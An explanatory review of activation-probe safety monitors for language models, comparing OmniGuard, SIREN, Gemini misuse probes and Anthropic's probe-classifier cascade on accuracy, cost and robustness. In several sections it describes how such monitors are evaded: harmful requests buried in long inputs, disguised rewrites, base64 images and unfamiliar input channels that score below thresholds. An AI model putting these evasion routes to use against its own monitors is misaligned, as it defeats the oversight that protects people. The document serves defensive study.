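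Circuit breakers make it harder for later layers to recover a harmful answer from the changed activations. In Llama-3, training changed only layers up to 20, and the loss also applied at layer 20. The later layers were unchanged and had learned to work with the original activations, so they can't easily produce the same answer from an activation at right angles to the original. The model's gibberish output suggests that the change does disrupt the answer. But this holds only for activations that resemble those from the training examples. A request in an unfamiliar input channel could produce harmful activations that training didn't change.

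*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the risk directly by using probes as the only signal for alignment training. It compared frozen probes with probes repeatedly refitted to the model's current activations. With refitted probes, the model's behaviour changed and remained monitorable, which is evidence against a blanket ban on training on internal signals. *HARC* takes a similar precaution by recomputing its directions during training.

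Refitting a probe may bring back some of the need for data from each channel. A probe refitted only on English text could track how a signal shifts in that text but miss a different shift in speech. Developers would therefore need at least some examples from every channel, and would have to check the model's answers to them as well as its activations.

They could also leave the activations unchanged and use a probe to stop harmful answers as the model writes them. Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-3 at the same rate of over-refusal. The average attack success rate over five test conditions was 32.6% without a defence, 9.0% with a simple probe, 6.8% with a more complex probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks did not target the probes, so these figures may overstate how well the probes work. Zou and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, because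 circuit breakers change activations so sharply that a probe could detect when they trigger. The system could then replace the gibberish with a clear refusal.

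## Harm detectors that read internal activations

A probe needs fewer resources than any other shared-representation defence because it leaves the model unchanged and calculates a harm score from activations the model already computes. When the score is high, the system can refuse, stop an answer partway through, or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate classifier.

### From an activation to a harm score

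A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. Suppose activations have only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. An activation of (2, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so p is 0.88. An activation of (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so p is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first.

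Like the refusal direction, w is a direction in activation space, but it is trained to classify the examples as accurately as possible. An input has one activation per token, so a probe needs a rule for combining them. Many probes average them, which is a serious weakness on long inputs.

### OmniGuard in 73 languages and codes

Verma and colleagues built their text detector on layer 57 of Llama 3.3 70B, the layer with the highest U-Score. The detector is a small neural network trained on that layer's averaged activations. Its two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, make it more flexible than a linear probe. The training data began as 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, which the researchers translated into other languages and codes. They trained on 37 of the 73 languages and codes and held out the rest.

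OmniGuard's developers compared it with other guard models, including the stricter version of Nvidia's AegisGuard and two models built for many languages, PolyGuard and DuoGuard. PolyGuard has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. DuoGuard is much smaller, and its developers used reinforcement learning to generate multilingual training data. OmniGuard averaged 86.22% accuracy over 53 natural languages and 73.06% over 20 codes.

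| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.25% | 85.56% | 73.06% |
| PolyGuard | 94.47% | 79.22% | 21.28% |
| AegisGuard (strict) | 88.14% | 76.26% | 83.21% |
| DuoGuard | 71.40% | 46.26% | 15.77% |

To make the comparison fairer, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard and DuoGuard on the same 37 languages and codes that OmniGuard had used. On the held-out languages and codes, OmniGuard scored 81.88%, PolyGuard 75.13% and DuoGuard 37.1%. OmniGuard was also about 120 times faster than DuoGuard, the fastest of the separate guard models, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

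### Tests without harmless inputs

A detector that flags everything is 100% accurate on a test set in which every input is harmful. The OmniGuard paper doesn't list which of its test sets include harmless inputs, but this can be inferred from the scores of another guard in the comparison. That guard almost never flagged anything, so nearly all its correct answers were on harmless inputs. Its accuracy was between 0% and 0.22% on nine of the 13 text sets and between 39% and 50% on the other four. So only those four (Thai tweets, Ukrainian text and two sets of mostly toxic or ordinary comments) seem to contain many harmless inputs.

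PolyGuard was more accurate than OmniGuard on all four of these sets, by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. OmniGuard averaged 73.4% across them. Fine-tuned PolyGuard also scored slightly higher on the two comment sets in the held-out languages and codes, with 74.1% and 72.3% against OmniGuard's 72.8% and 71.4%. OmniGuard's overall lead therefore comes from sets where flagging more can only raise a detector's score.

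The score on codes is even harder to interpret. It averages seven test sets, of which five contain only harmful inputs and two are about half harmless. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 14% and one that always did would score about 86%, well above OmniGuard. Flagging a random 82% of the encoded inputs would give

(5 × 0.82 + 2 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ 0.73,

which matches OmniGuard's result. The 73.06% is therefore not evidence that OmniGuard can tell harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text. PolyGuard's 21.28% mainly means that it let most encoded text through.

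OmniGuard does more than flag everything, though, since that would score only about 53% on the four mixed sets. On those sets, the detector on layer 57 scored 73.4%, compared with 64.4% for layer 10, 68.3% for layer 75 and 59.1% for the last layer. This difference between layers is the best evidence that building on the shared concept space helps, although Verma and colleagues compared only four layers.

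### A separate detector for each modality

OmniGuard is really three detectors, each with its own model, layer and training data.

| Input | Model and layer | Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 | 2,800 prompts in 37 languages and codes | 86.22% (natural languages) |
| Images | Molmo-7B, layer 22 | 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless image requests | 88.31% |
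| Speech | LLaMA-Omni 8B, layer 21 | The English prompts as synthetic speech | 93.09% |

The detectors therefore still needed training data from each channel, even with a shared layer. The shared layer may have reduced the amount, since a few thousand examples were enough for each detector. Verma and colleagues did not report training a detector on typed requests and applying it, without changes, to speech and images in the same model, which would directly test whether the representation is shared across channels.

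The image results have the same weakness as many of the text results, because the paper describes every image test set as harmful. OmniGuard caught between 98.8% and 100% of requests in images that were rotated, mirrored or had words replaced. But it caught only 0.40% when the image showed base64 text, while Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, flagged 98.80% of the same images. The test had no harmless base64 images, so we can't tell whether Llama Guard 3 Vision decoded the text or reacted to its appearance.

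For speech, Verma and colleagues used the same text-to-speech program to create the training data and many of the tests, which made the detector's task easier than it would be with real voices. The detector still caught 91.14% of 350 harmful spoken questions from Yang and colleagues. Its lowest score, 82.03%, was on the only speech set that seems to include harmless inputs. The text detector scored 93.2% on the same inputs in English.

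A detector may need very little data to cover a new channel. A version of the text detector trained only on English was about 50% accurate on requests disguised as program code, and its accuracy rose to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples. However, the harmful requests and the harmless comments came from different collections, so the detector may have learned to tell the collections apart.

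### Combining layers

Choosing a single layer discards information from the others. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, present SIREN, a detector that uses all of them. They train a linear probe on every layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights toward zero, and keep the numbers with the largest weights. They then multiply the numbers from each layer by

α = (f − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f),

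where f is the F1 score of that layer's probe, a measure that falls when a detector misses harm or raises false alarms. If three layers score 70, 75 and 79, their weights are 0, 0.56 and 1. A small neural network combines the results.

On Qwen3-4B, the best single layer reached an F1 score of about 79 and SIREN reached 86.7. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that Alibaba fine-tuned from the same base model, scored 83.4, although it has about 250 times as many trained parameters. SIREN had an advantage because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the seven datasets they tested on. SIREN also did better than the guard models on a dataset of reasoning traces it had not trained on. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether SIREN works across languages or modalities.

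*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri et al., 2026) covers 16 languages other than English but uses a separate probe for each. Each probe uses 200 training examples and the layer that best separates safe from unsafe prompts in that language. With Llama 3.2 3B, F1 scores ranged from 0.750 in Arabic to 0.835 in German. The study shows that a few hundred examples can produce a useful probe in a new language, but not that a probe trained on one language works in another.

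Some of that performance may come from surface features. BERT-base, a small model that Google trained on English text, scored up to 0.737 in Thai, close to Llama's 0.773. BERT probably understands little Thai, so its probe may have relied on clues such as length or punctuation. Even a detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on a set that is half harmful.

Ermellino and colleagues' experiment does not test their claim that the probe direction w causes the model to treat a prompt as unsafe. They subtracted w from an activation h and the verdict changed to safe, but that verdict came from the same probe. The probe's score depends on w · h, so subtracting a positive multiple of w always lowers it. A causal test would have to measure whether the model's own answers changed.

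### Long inputs in Gemini

Even in typed text, a probe can fail when an input differs from its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined a short harmful request with large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

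Averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose a request takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, in an input of 100,000 tokens where all the others score −1. The average is

(100 × 5 − 99,900 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −0.99,

so the input looks harmless. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues tried two main fixes. The first, MultiMax probes, uses the highest token score instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the result. But a long input also contains more tokens that could score high by accident, and one MultiMax probe flagged 82.14% of harmless long inputs. The second fix takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one stray token has less influence.

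The overall error in the table is a weighted average over all the tests, with false alarms on ordinary requests weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
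| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve it, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The method it found on its own was similar to MultiMax and had an overall error of 2.53%.

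The probe that uses the highest ten-token average still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. No probe was best on every test, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad reliability requires diverse training data as well as a good design. Longer inputs are arguably a smaller change than speech or a new language, since the words and the model stay the same. Developers therefore have little reason to assume, without testing, that a probe trained on typed English will work in other channels.

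Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini in a cascade. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Gemini. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

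### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training data comes from written rules about what Claude may and may not answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together and checks the answer as the model writes it. Compared with checking the request and answer separately, it made the system harder to break but required 50% more computation.

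To reduce the cost, they put a linear probe in front. It reads the protected model's activations at every token and passes suspicious exchanges to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Training a probe to monitor an answer in progress is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. If an exchange becomes harmful only in its last paragraph, ordinary training would teach the probe that the harmless opening was harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give high-scoring positions more weight in training. A position that scores 2 counts about 55 times (e⁴) as much as one that scores −2, so the harmless opening has little influence. The averaging also prevents a single unusual token from stopping an answer.

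Their probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, and more succeeded when the probe used fewer layers. Along with the SIREN results, this suggests that the best detector needs more than the layer where channels align best.

People paid to attack the system looked for methods that worked on many questions. In the table, a method counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as an answer from an unprotected model.

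| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

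The final system used about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needed. During a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation when it protects Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on compute use is much stronger than the evidence on robustness. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no method that worked on all eight questions. But if the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the oldest one, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find methods that worked on all the questions against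 the cascade without a probe. A similar effort might succeed against the final system.

### What independent errors buy

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an external classifier together stopped more attacks than two external classifiers together, even though all of them had been trained on similar data. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) likewise reports in its abstract that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors.

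The likely reason is that the two kinds of detector work from different information. An external classifier has to interpret the text on its own, and two classifiers built from similar models will tend to misread the same passages. A probe uses the protected model's interpretation, so if Claude can decode a message that a smaller classifier can't read, the probe may detect harm that the classifier misses. But the classifier can use its whole network to recognize patterns that the probe, a weighted sum of activations, does not capture.

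Suppose a probe and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the classifier misses 40% of the attacks that the probe misses, 4% get through (0.1 × 0.4). If they always miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one detector. Using both can also block more harmless requests, because two detectors that each flag 0.1% of them could together flag almost 0.2%.

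In a simple cascade, independence instead reduces false alarms. The second detector checks only what the first one flags, and the cascade blocks a request only if both flag it. If the first detector flags 5% of harmless requests and the second flags 1%, the cascade blocks only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of them. But an attack succeeds if either detector misses it, so with the same miss rates, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of attacks get through, compared with 10% for one detector.

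Developers can therefore set the first threshold very low, so that the probe misses few attacks, and rely on the second stage to filter out its false alarms. Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused about one in 110 of those exchanges. Combining the two scores at the second stage also catches some attacks that the classifier alone would miss. If the probe scores an exchange 3 and the classifier scores it −1, the final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2, which is still on the harmful side.

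### A single point of failure

A developer doesn't have to rely on the probe alone, because the model's own refusals and an external classifier can catch some of what it misses. The results for combined detectors therefore weaken the objection that one attack on the shared representation could defeat the safeguard in every channel at once, while separate training for each channel might limit the damage to one.

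But if a harmful request scores below the probe's threshold, it never reaches the external classifier. This is a particular risk for unfamiliar input channels. If speech shifts activations toward the harmless side, many harmful recordings could fall below the threshold. Developers could calibrate the threshold separately for speech, or send all speech to the second stage, which would take more compute. The main results for Gemini and Claude are not broken down by language or modality, so they don't show whether either system has this problem.

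Anthropic's probe and external classifiers could also fail together, because they learned from data based on the same rules and might both miss a kind of harm that the rules leave out.

A safeguard can also fail because nobody switched it on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on chats with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. More accurate or more independent detectors would not have helped, but the model's own safety training would still have applied.

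### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker can defeat an activation monitor by finding inputs that produce harmful answers but activations the monitor scores as harmless. Researchers disagree about how hard this is. Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes withstood attacks better than text classifiers did, whatever access the attacker had. But Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

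Their results show why the answer may depend on the attack. The probe that uses the highest ten-token average missed 2.41% of requests that used publicly known attack methods, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.74%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the requests, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. A cascade that sends Flash only the requests the probe is unsure about would not catch disguised requests that the probe confidently scored as harmless.

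Anthropic's results against human attackers look better, but the two tests are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues tested a whole system, and an attacker had to obtain detailed answers to several questions to succeed, while Kramár and colleagues counted every request that a detector missed. Requests for help with cyberattacks may also be harder to detect than requests about chemical or biological weapons, because security professionals regularly ask for similar help for legitimate reasons.

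### Probes in deployed models

Google has deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. In February 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was introducing probes to flag possible misuse while Claude generates an answer. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic introduced six probes with Claude Opus 4.6, all for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it might also block malicious traffic in real time.

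Later in 2026, Anthropic described the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, without saying whether they use probes. Anthropic set them to block more borderline requests than the classifiers for earlier models. They are meant to stop penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do routinely, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking. They also block a large share of lower-risk requests as a safety margin. A refusal rate as low as 0.05% is therefore not typical of every subject. Where harmful and legitimate requests are nearly identical, reading the model's activations more accurately may not be enough to tell them apart.
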